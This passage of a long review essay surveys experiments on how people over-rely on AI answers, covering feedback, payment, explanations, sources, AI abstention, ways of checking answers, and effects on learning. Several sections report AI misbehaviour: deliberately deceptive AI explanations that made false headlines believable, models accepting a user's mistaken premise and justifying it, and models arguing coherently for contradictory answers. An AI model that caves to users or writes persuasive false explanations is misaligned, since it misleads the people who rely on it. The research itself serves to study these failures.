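The percentages are the share of students who switched to the adviser's answer on the last question. They are much lower in the third experiment because the researchers chose that question differently. In the first two experiments, it was one the student had been least sure about (just over 20% confidence on average). In the third, it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant was always arguing for a wrong answer.

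In the third experiment, the assistant gave a wrong answer to the last question, whether it had always been right or always been wrong before. Without feedback, 38% of people followed that answer if the assistant had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, a gap that could easily be chance. Feedback raised the first figure to 67% and lowered the second to 21%. There were about 50 people in each group, so neither change looks like chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people can adjust to an AI's reliability when somebody promptly tells them the truth. But if feedback had led people to examine the argument in front of them, both figures should have fallen. People seem to have used it to decide how far to defer to the assistant.

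Deferring was reasonable given the evidence the students had. The researchers had picked the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. After feedback, a student with the helpful assistant knew that it had been right all four times and that her own confident answers had been right only twice. Under the effort view, people should follow the odds like this. But relying on a good record can also lead them into an error they would otherwise have avoided.

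The first experiment gives the other side some support. After the assistant had made four errors in a row, all of which the students knew about, they still switched to its answer 61% of the time. A student going by its record would have kept her own answer. The researchers estimated that students would have switched about 40% of the time anyway because they were so unsure, which leaves about 20 points that neither the record nor uncertainty explains. People also began by trusting the AI. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record.

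### Noticing a wrong argument without distrusting its source

The students had some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In the third experiment, those who had a conversation but no feedback adopted the assistant's answer in 81% of early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. There was no such gap with bare hints (25% for true ones and 32% for false ones). Hearing the AI's reasons therefore helped students distinguish good answers from bad ones, but also made them more likely to adopt the bad ones.

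How well people could do this depended on what they knew, or thought they knew. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true answer was about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points more persuasive for people who had been 90% confident. Most people who ask a chatbot something are presumably closer to the 50% group.

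What people noticed in one conversation barely affected the next. In the second experiment, students rated how often each assistant was wrong on a seven-point scale. They gave the one that was always wrong a higher rating (4.0) than the one that was always right (3.0), yet both won the last argument about nine times in ten. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. This is hard to reconcile with the effort view, because the students had some information about how often each assistant was wrong and did not act on it.

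Feedback worked even when people received only a bare hint, with no conversation. A hint contains no argument to examine, yet 25% of people followed the hints with a good record, compared with 6% for those with a bad one. In the main analysis, the effect of the record was not reliably smaller for hints than for conversations. People could have been judging both by their record alone, as one can learn to trust or ignore a barometer without knowing how it works.

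Human advisers fit this account less well, because a perfect record hardly helped them. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often without understanding it. Even when that answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". An explanation like that could easily cancel the benefit of having been right four times. Prejudice in favour of machines is a less likely reason, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, and those with a human adviser were about equally likely to be persuaded whichever they thought it was.

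In the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking, were about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer. People who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no less likely to adopt it. The 4-point difference is small compared with the effect of feedback, which reduced agreement with the always-wrong assistant by 27 points. It also fits both views, because someone who enjoys thinking finds checking less of an effort and may need less prompting to start.

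### Payment without feedback

Marcoccia and colleagues instead tested incentives without feedback in three of their five experiments on film details, with 2,508 people in all. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. As before, the answers from Step 3.5 Flash were nearly always wrong.

Payment made people somewhat more accurate and more willing to decline to answer. In the second of the three experiments, where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked it less often than those without (4.5 versus 5.3 times in six questions). They also got more answers right (16% versus 11%) and declined to answer more often (8% versus 2%). In the third, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share of "I don't know"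 answers from 1% to 7%. Paid participants without AI declined 39% of the time. The researchers had expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but payment raised that willingness by similar, modest amounts with and without AI.

Accepting the AI's answers still cost paid participants money in that last experiment. Those with AI were right on 14% of questions, declined to answer 7% and were wrong on 79%, which works out to an average loss of 6.5 cents per question under the payment rule. Those without AI were right on 27%, declined 39% and were wrong on 34%, so they lost less than a cent per question. Answering "I don't know" to all six questions would have left a participant better off than the average in either group.

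This is weaker support for acceptance as a default than it looks, because nobody told the participants that they were losing money. Someone who believes that an AI is right nine times in ten expects to gain 8 cents by repeating its answer, so a person who calculates carefully but overestimates the AI's accuracy makes the same mistake. The participants had a motive to check the answers, but they lacked information and, unless they looked the answers up, the ability to check. The researchers didn't record who looked them up.

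A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), gave people more opportunity to check. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They could search the web, and some also had a fact-checking assistant built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, and it judged only 60.5% of them correctly. Some workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

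The bonus slowed people down, so it probably made them try harder. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, workers without the assistant gave the right rating 67% of the time with the bonus and 61% without it. But the bonus did not reduce overreliance among those who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict. When the assistant was wrong, their odds of giving the right rating were a bit under half those of unassisted workers if neither group had a bonus, and about a third if both did.

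Jain and colleagues contrast this with the maze experiment in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance. One likely reason for the difference is that people can see whether a wall blocks the path in a maze, while a worker who has read three web pages may still find the assistant's interpretation of them convincing. The bonus was also all or nothing, and average accuracy was around 70%, so some workers may have decided that the 80% it required was out of reach and stopped trying.

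### Paying people to work alone

Employers can also change what they pay for. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a formula for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer without attempting the task:

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and solving the problem takes effort she values at a penny, the last term is one-sixth, so she should accept the AI's answer even when it is up to about 17 percentage points less accurate than she is. On this account, people can over-rely on AI without being mistaken about it, because the extra accuracy doesn't earn them enough to justify the effort.

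In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's suggested label and its confidence, then chose to accept the suggestion or label the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any right answer. The second earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus another 3 if they had labelled the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus another 6 if they had labelled the photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

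| Payment | Accepted without trying | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus for solving when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Holstein and colleagues paid people a bonus for clicking "solve". People responded strongly to the money, as the effort view predicts, but accuracy hardly changed. With the bonus on every image, they accepted far fewer suggestions, even for images on which the AI did better than people (30% instead of 73%). They also chose to solve the problem and then submitted the AI's own answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% for the group without a bonus. Some of them will have agreed with the AI's answer, but one participant admitted to choosing "solve" for the bonus even when the AI was right.

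### When the AI declines to answer

An AI could give people information about its reliability by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people treat the advice such an AI does give. In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. They answered first and then saw advice that the researchers had generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI advised some participants every time. The others learned at the start that it would advise only when it judged its input useful, and on two of the eight decisions it displayed "No advice available". Participants never found out which answers were right. On the last two decisions the AI advised everyone, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its suggestion.

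The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest switched 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes declined to advise, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. The other 340 switched less often if the AI had sometimes declined (68.1%, compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Actual skill, judged by people's first answers, did not predict how they responded.

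All the advice was sound, so participants improved by rejecting good advice less often. The experiment did not test an AI that sometimes stays silent but still gives some wrong advice, and being more willing to accept that AI's advice could do harm. The researchers chose at random when the AI stayed silent, so participants could learn nothing from its silence. Self-rated experts did not become more confident in the AI's recommendations.

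Wolczynski and colleagues think that declining to give advice spared self-rated experts the work of reconciling the AI's view with their own. These experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes declined (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale), but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 points by which acceptance rose.

In the group that received advice every time, when self-rated experts had chosen a poor option, they took the AI's correction 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later, although this decline was only marginally significant. This result bears on the dispute between the two views because both usually assume that accepting the AI's answer is the easy course. Here the person's own answer was already filled in on the screen, so leaving it there was easier. People who trust their own judgment may save effort by ignoring an AI, and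 a design that asks for their answer first makes this easier.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

Few researchers have looked at feedback directly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and human–AI pairs. Participants were told whether they had been right in only 10 of the studies, and none of the 74 varied this experimentally. Where people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the pair did about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people got both, the pair did better by about the same amount, though the uncertainty range for this second estimate includes zero. The studies also differed in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause.

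Jones and colleagues have since randomised feedback, and Marcoccia and colleagues have randomised payment. But the two studies used different questions, models and participants, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. A direct test would give everyone the same questions and the same chatbot, and randomly assign them to payment, feedback, both or neither. The questions should be ones that people can answer if they try, such as short sums, because otherwise people may fail to check only because they can't. Researchers should also record whether people worked through the questions themselves.

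If payment alone made people catch many more errors while still accepting right answers, that would strongly support the effort view, since these people could have checked before but lacked a reason to. If feedback alone made them accept everything from a good chatbot and reject everything from a bad one, they would be relying on its record instead of checking its answers. If they kept accepting errors that simple arithmetic would expose, even with money at stake and after repeated feedback about errors, acceptance would look much more like a default. A fifth group could see the chatbot's past accuracy at the start and get no feedback on their own answers. This would separate the effect of knowing how accurate the chatbot is from the effect of feeling bad about being wrong.

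In Shaw and Nave's study, people who received payment and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers but not more of its right ones. Learning about the chatbot's record can't explain this by itself. The chatbot was right or wrong at random, so its record could justify only a general distrust, which would have led people to reject more of its right answers too. At least some of them must therefore have been working on the puzzles themselves. It is still unknown whether the payment or the feedback prompted them to.

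## Whether engaging closely protects people from wrong answers

Engaging closely with a chatbot may not protect people from its wrong answers. Users are often told to engage critically by reading the reasoning, asking questions and pushing back. This advice should work if people follow wrong answers because nothing made them stop and think. But an explanation is also an argument for the answer, and it can be convincing even when the answer is false. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI persuaded people more than bare hints did. Someone who engages closely could therefore end up more confident in a wrong answer than someone who only glanced at it. If the kind of engagement matters most, the result should depend on what the person compares the explanation with.

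### Explanations for false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how adding an explanation changes the effect of a wrong answer. In the study, 589 American adults each rated 20 news headlines, some true and some false, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. Roughly half of the participants saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", and the others also saw a short reason. The researchers prompted GPT-3, an early language model, to argue for both the right and the wrong label. They generated several reasons for each headline and used the best.

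Wrong labels misled people even without a reason, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding a reason raised it by another 0.32 points, and lowered belief in true headlines by another 0.72. (The last figure may measure the difference between the two kinds of headline, in which case the drop itself was about 0.4 points.)

Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than right ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and it may be weak evidence that wrong explanations are more persuasive. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after a correct explanation, but down three after a wrong one.

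Reflective thinkers were not clearly protected from wrong answers. Participants who did better on three puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were not reliably harder to mislead, with or without explanations. Three puzzles are a crude measure of reflective thinking, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result gives little reason to think that a reflective temperament is enough.

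The logic of the explanation did affect what people believed. The researchers called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's label was right. Suppose the AI calls a headline true, and the headline says that a town's library will close on Friday. "The council is closing every public building on Friday" would be a valid explanation. "The council has cut the library's budget" would be invalid, because the library could lose money and stay open. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people believed the headline about 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no reliable difference.

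This is useful evidence that some people read the explanations, because someone who only noticed that there was an explanation would have responded the same way whether or not it was valid. It is not conclusive, since each headline had only one wrong explanation, and the headlines with valid ones may have been more believable for other reasons. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That would help with the argument about the library's budget but not the one about the closure of every public building, because a valid argument for a false headline must contain at least one false claim, and people cannot tell which one from logic alone.

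### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The explanations came from GPT-4o and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches, and they were not told which answers were right.

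| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

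People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation. At the rates in the table, though, they would do better with sources alone than with an explanation only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate chatbot, the extra right answers they accepted after reading an explanation would outweigh the extra wrong ones.

The links also helped less than they might have. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one gave the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the sources were real and generally accurate. Those who did not open one were right 24% of the time, but the people who opened links may have been more careful anyway.

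Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted themselves, which gave a test of whether people notice contradictions. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. Some people therefore seem to have checked the argument, although the difference may partly reflect which three questions were involved. Most still accepted the wrong answer when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph.

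### Why a coherent explanation is weak evidence

Someone who gets a bare answer from a chatbot can judge it only by what she already knows and how much she trusts the chatbot. An explanation gives her more claims to compare with her own knowledge, and she can check whether the answer follows from them. If she knows nothing about the subject, however, she can judge only whether the claims fit together and whether the text sounds competent. A language model's explanations are usually coherent and sound competent even when the model is wrong, so she becomes more confident than she would have been with the bare answer.

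The explanations that Kim and colleagues used show how little those tests can reveal. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. A reader who spotted every contradiction would therefore catch a quarter of the mistakes. Of the 21 explanations without a contradiction, 12 were for right answers, so she could be 57% sure of an answer that came with one of them, up from 50% before reading. Participants were much more confident than that. Among those who saw an explanation without sources, average confidence was 5.3 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.5 when it was wrong.

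People also can't rely much on a feeling of having understood to tell them when an answer is wrong. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 students and recent graduates use a chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. Some used an ordinary chatbot running on Llama 4 Maverick. The others used a version that asked them to explain its answers back, one that raised counterarguments, or one that gave hints.

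After learning the concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher gave their written explanations an average of 1.9 out of 3. People who had to explain the answers back rated their understanding lower (4.32) and scored higher (2.36), though the difference in scores could be due to chance. On the puzzle, the ordinary chatbot's users averaged 1.4 out of 4, and only the group with hints did reliably better. The groups rated the work as similarly demanding, so people could not have used their own effort to judge how much they had learned.

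The ordinary chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the summaries and quizzes that the other versions offered, so Eleftheriou and colleagues cannot attribute the gap to a single feature. They measured learning and did not plant any wrong answers, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people handle them. If people check answers only when they feel confused, they will not check a clear explanation, even when it is wrong.

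Personal questions may have no fact to check, so people have to judge the reasons in some other way. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated an AI's conclusion from the reasons for it. They had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with advice from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one chatbot recommended the party because being there shows care. A second recommended it because going would help her reputation. The third recommended staying at home, arguing that she would be a better friend in the long run if she did not overextend herself.

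When asked which chatbot they would consult about a similar decision, people most often chose the one that matched their values but not the decision those values favoured (40% of cases). They chose the one that matched both in 31% of cases and the one that matched only the decision in 29%. An argument based on what someone cares about can apparently make an unexpected recommendation attractive. A chatbot that knew a user's values could use such arguments to make almost any recommendation appealing.

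Park and colleagues suggest a more favourable interpretation: people may want advice that shows them an alternative they had not considered. The two chatbots that recommended the favoured decision were about equally popular although their reasons differed, so matching reasons alone did not attract people. The preference also disappeared when participants chose a chatbot for new tasks without seeing its advice first. The experiment recorded which chatbot people would ask, not whether they took its advice, and the dilemmas had no wrong answers. It therefore shows what makes reasons appealing, but not whether they lead people into error.

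### Checking inside and outside the conversation

A person who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot whether it is sure, or have it explain the answer again. This is the easiest check, but the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. She can also compare the answer with something the chatbot did not produce, such as an encyclopedia, her own calculation or an answer she wrote down beforehand.

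In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues asked participants to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each later square held twice as many as the one before it. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources revealed the mistake.

Suppose a chatbot answers as if the board has 64 squares, like a chessboard. It calculates that the amount doubles 63 times, so the last square holds 2⁶³ grains, or about 9.2 quintillion. When the user asks if it is sure, the chatbot repeats the doubling (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and gets the same result. She then asks for a simpler explanation and gets the same number in simpler words. Every step follows from the one before, so she finds no error in the answer.

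She then looks at a photograph of a Go board and counts 18 rows of 18 squares. That makes 324 squares, so the answer should be 2³²³, a number with 98 digits. A check outside the conversation works only if it tests the step that is wrong. A calculator would not have helped her, because it would have confirmed that 2⁶³ is about 9.2 quintillion, but in the Brazil example, dividing 213 by 430 is enough to expose the mistake.

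The two kinds of check differ in how often a wrong answer passes. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right. When asked if it is sure, it keeps 88 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Of the 96 answers it keeps, 8 are wrong, so the risk of error falls only from 10% to about 8%. If a reference book instead confirms 86 of the right answers and 1 of the wrong ones, the risk of error among those 87 answers is about 1%.

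In the study with the Go board, 16 people used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, to answer three questions each. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up requests, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same final answer, and in the other three they changed a wrong answer to a right one. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some people said they felt more confident partly because ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

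Over both rounds, participants gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. In four other cases, they checked sources but still accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer. Asking questions within the chat also helped one person, who noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked about the details over three more exchanges and reached the right answer. These numbers are much too small to compare the two methods reliably, but they fit the larger experiment, in which sources reduced overreliance.

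Pushing back can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, reports that models often accept a user's mistaken premise even when they have the correct information, and then justify doing so with plausible reasons. A user who says "I think you're wrong" may therefore hear her own suspicion repeated with better arguments. She may learn little about which answer is right, whether the chatbot stands firm or backs down.

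Users do better to ask the same chatbot a question that could expose a contradiction. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. A user who asks both questions in separate chats and gets two yeses knows that at least one answer is wrong. If the answers are consistent, however, they may both depend on the same mistake.

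Checks inside and outside the conversation are harder to tell apart when a chatbot can search the web. Asking it for a source leads to an outside check only if the user opens the source or the chatbot's new answer actually depends on it. A user who reads only the chatbot's summary of the source is still relying on the chatbot.

An answer someone writes down before consulting a chatbot is independent of it, but only as good as the person's knowledge. Everyone in the headline experiment rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, and many still moved towards that verdict when it was wrong. Having a previous answer can also make people less careful if the AI agrees with it. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

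### What prior knowledge adds

Prior knowledge lets a person check the claims in an explanation as well as the connections between them. A Go player would recognize that "64 squares" is wrong without following the rest of the explanation. Knowing when Australia has its winter made the student in the summer example suspicious, but it didn't protect him from a confident explanation about ocean currents. If he had also known that the Earth is closest to the sun in early January, he could have rejected any version of the chatbot's answer.

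A reader with some knowledge can also check an answer with less effort, because she has an idea of which claim is doubtful and where to look it up. Without that knowledge, she might check the arithmetic and never think to check the board. This helps explain why people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were much better at telling true arguments from false ones on questions where they had been confident of their own answer.

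In the headline experiment, however, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a wrong explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people overestimated their ability to judge the AI's claims. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so people convinced by an explanation may have felt better informed because of it. The researchers call for a test of people's actual knowledge, which may differ from how they rate themselves.

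Even careful readers can miss a false claim outside their own field. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, also covers an experiment with trivia, for which the researchers checked the facts themselves. One printed example is the statement that a plane's black box is black, which they list as true. The explanation they label honest mentions matte black paint, and the one they label deceptive correctly states that the box is bright orange. The mistake may be confined to the printed table, and it does not affect the results for headlines. Both explanations are fluent and logically sound, but anyone who has seen a photograph of a flight recorder would know which one to believe.

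## Whether engagement itself produces better understanding, and whether the effect lasts

People who question an AI's answers often understand more afterwards, but they may have been more capable, better informed or more motivated to begin with. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, for example, the developers who asked conceptual questions had chosen to work that way. Teachers and designers would achieve little by encouraging other people to question AI answers unless the questioning itself improves understanding.

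Suppose a class of 100 students revises with a chatbot. Half know the subject well and will score 80 on the test, and the other half will score 50, whether or not they question the chatbot's answers. Of the strong students, 40 question the answers, compared with 10 of the weak ones. The 50 students who question the answers average 74, and the other 50 average 56. A researcher would find an 18-point advantage for questioning, although questioning has no effect on the scores.

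A test before the revision session would expose the mistake, because within each half the questioners score the same as everyone else. But motivation and curiosity are harder to measure than prior knowledge and could create the same false advantage.

### Surveys of people who use AI

Much of the evidence that AI weakens thinking comes from surveys that question people only once. In one, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers, from social workers to programmers, for three examples of using AI at work. According to *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025), workers who had more trust in the AI's accuracy said they had thought less critically about its output.

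Lee and colleagues worry that when AI does the routine work, people lose the practice they need to handle exceptions. Their survey cannot test this, because it recorded how much people said they had thought and did not measure how well they worked without AI. People may also trust AI most on tasks it does well, where there is less to criticise.

Gerlich combined a survey with interviews and found that heavy users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking assessments, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* The pattern was strongest among younger people, while people with more education tended to keep their analytical skills by comparing several sources. Gerlich attributes the link to cognitive offloading, but the cause could also run the other way, because people who find critical thinking difficult have more reason to offload it. The direction of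 cause is also unclear in a 2026 American Psychological Association study of 1,923 adults. People who challenged AI suggestions reported more confidence, but confident people may be more willing to challenge an AI.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits of thought. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand why things work. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. Neither experience with AI nor more years at university seemed to protect students.

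Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine AI use weakens students' habits of thought, which makes them rely on AI even more. They acknowledge that a one-time survey shows only associations. The results would be the same if students who dislike reflecting hand more of their work to AI, but using it has no effect on their habits of thought.

The students also reported every measure themselves, in a single questionnaire that took 7 to 10 minutes. Their answers about trust in AI and about reflection overlapped so much that they almost counted as measures of the same thing (0.84, where the researchers' limit was 0.90). Some of that overlap could come from how people fill in questionnaires, although the researchers' statistical checks found no sign of this. People who start using AI heavily may also become more aware of how little they reflect, and rate themselves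 lower even though they reflect as much as before.

### Programmers who practise with AI

Studies can avoid relying on people's descriptions of themselves by using records of what they did. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for a rating. Yao distinguishes programmers who use AI instead of practising from those who use it while practising, for instance to get hints or check their own attempts. Programmers in both groups can submit the same correct program, but only those in the second group should get better at programming.

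Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in how people practiced. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. He combined these three signs into one score. He also identified the users who had reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

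| Group | Link between a stronger AI-like pattern and later results |
|---|---|
| Codeforces users not linked to the finals | Rating gains about 18 points smaller per standard deviation |
| Codeforces users linked to the finals | No reliable difference in rating gains |
| University finalists who began competing after mid-2021 | Higher team scores in the contest without AI (p = 0.055) |

The 18 points are about 6% of the average rating gain of 300. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also restrict outside help, exclude people who let AI do their practice. Those who remain have used it alongside their own work, so more AI use goes with more skill. The difference between the groups was largest among people who began competing after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, appeared in 2021. It was close to zero among those who started before 2019, as expected if AI was the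 cause.

But Yao inferred the two ways of using AI from who qualified for the finals, so the selection problem remains. Talented and ambitious programmers reach them, and they might have improved with or without AI. Yao adds that the prospect of a contest without AI may lead some people to practise differently, which his data cannot separate from selection.

The AI-like pattern also may not reflect AI use. It became more common gradually, with no jump when ChatGPT appeared, and the change was largest on problems that AI handles badly. The result for finalists comes from only 67 people, and teammates receive the same score. This result is therefore weak evidence that practising alongside AI builds skill, and somewhat better evidence that two people with similar practice records can differ in what they can do alone.

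### Trials that assign the form of help

Random assignment solves the selection problem for whatever the researchers assign. In the school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, described in the first section, chance decided whether students practised with a plain chatbot, with one that gave hints, or without AI. Prior ability therefore cannot explain why the plain chatbot's users did worse on the exam than the students without AI. Fan notes that both chatbots used the same model with different instructions, so the model cannot explain why the hint version's users showed no detectable loss.

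The trial gives good evidence that a chatbot that gives students solutions can harm learning, but much less evidence that engaging with an AI improves understanding. Students given hints did much better than those without AI during practice, but about the same in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without adding any benefit that lasted after the AI was removed.

Kreijkes and colleagues found a similar drawback in reading, according to Choudhuri and colleagues. Secondary-school students who relied on AI-generated notes found comprehension tasks easier and put in less effort, but they remembered less than students who wrote their own notes. Students who write their own notes have to decide what matters and put it in their own words, but they also work harder, so the comparison does not show whether the kind or the amount of engagement made the difference.

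AI can also leave the whole task to the learner and comment on the result. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan summarises, 968 adults practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about 0.98 standard deviations on most of the skills measured. This is a very large effect, but people practise this skill by conversing, and a chatbot may be unusually well suited to that.

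An ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning, either. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay in supervised sessions, with or without AI. The AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and most of that advantage remained a week later. Studying for one session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so access to AI added about a quarter to what students would have learned anyway. Access to AI did not make students rate their own knowledge higher, and it hardly changed the quality of their essays.

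Some of the immediate gain may not be learning, because students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Students who had asked the AI for text instead of explanations lost their gains when they no longer had it, but this comparison again has the selection problem, because the students chose what to ask for. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 adults, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. According to Fan, the loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints, but they too had chosen what to ask for.

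Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The typical published result is therefore mildly positive, although the trials that found harm are better known. The average may be too favourable, because a review of AI in mathematics education that Fan cites found signs of substantial publication bias, in which studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. The average also combines very different tools, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a chatbot that a student uses to finish her homework.

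### Why recent tutor trials disagree

Several large trials of AI tutors in real courses, published in 2026, had results ranging from a clear gain to a clear loss. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the most encouraging of the school trials, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2%.

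Students in these classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside organisation wrote and ran. That is enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile, although the interval (0.03 to 0.49) includes very small effects. Students who started with higher scores gained more. If the reported trend is linear, students who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and those who started one below gained about 0.06.

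Only 5% of the conversations focused on getting answers, so these students seem to have engaged in the intended way. But the classrooms with Gemini also got pair work and a set lesson structure, while the others kept their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups had received the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the results. The trial still cannot show how much students would have gained from the same lessons with a good set of printed questions.

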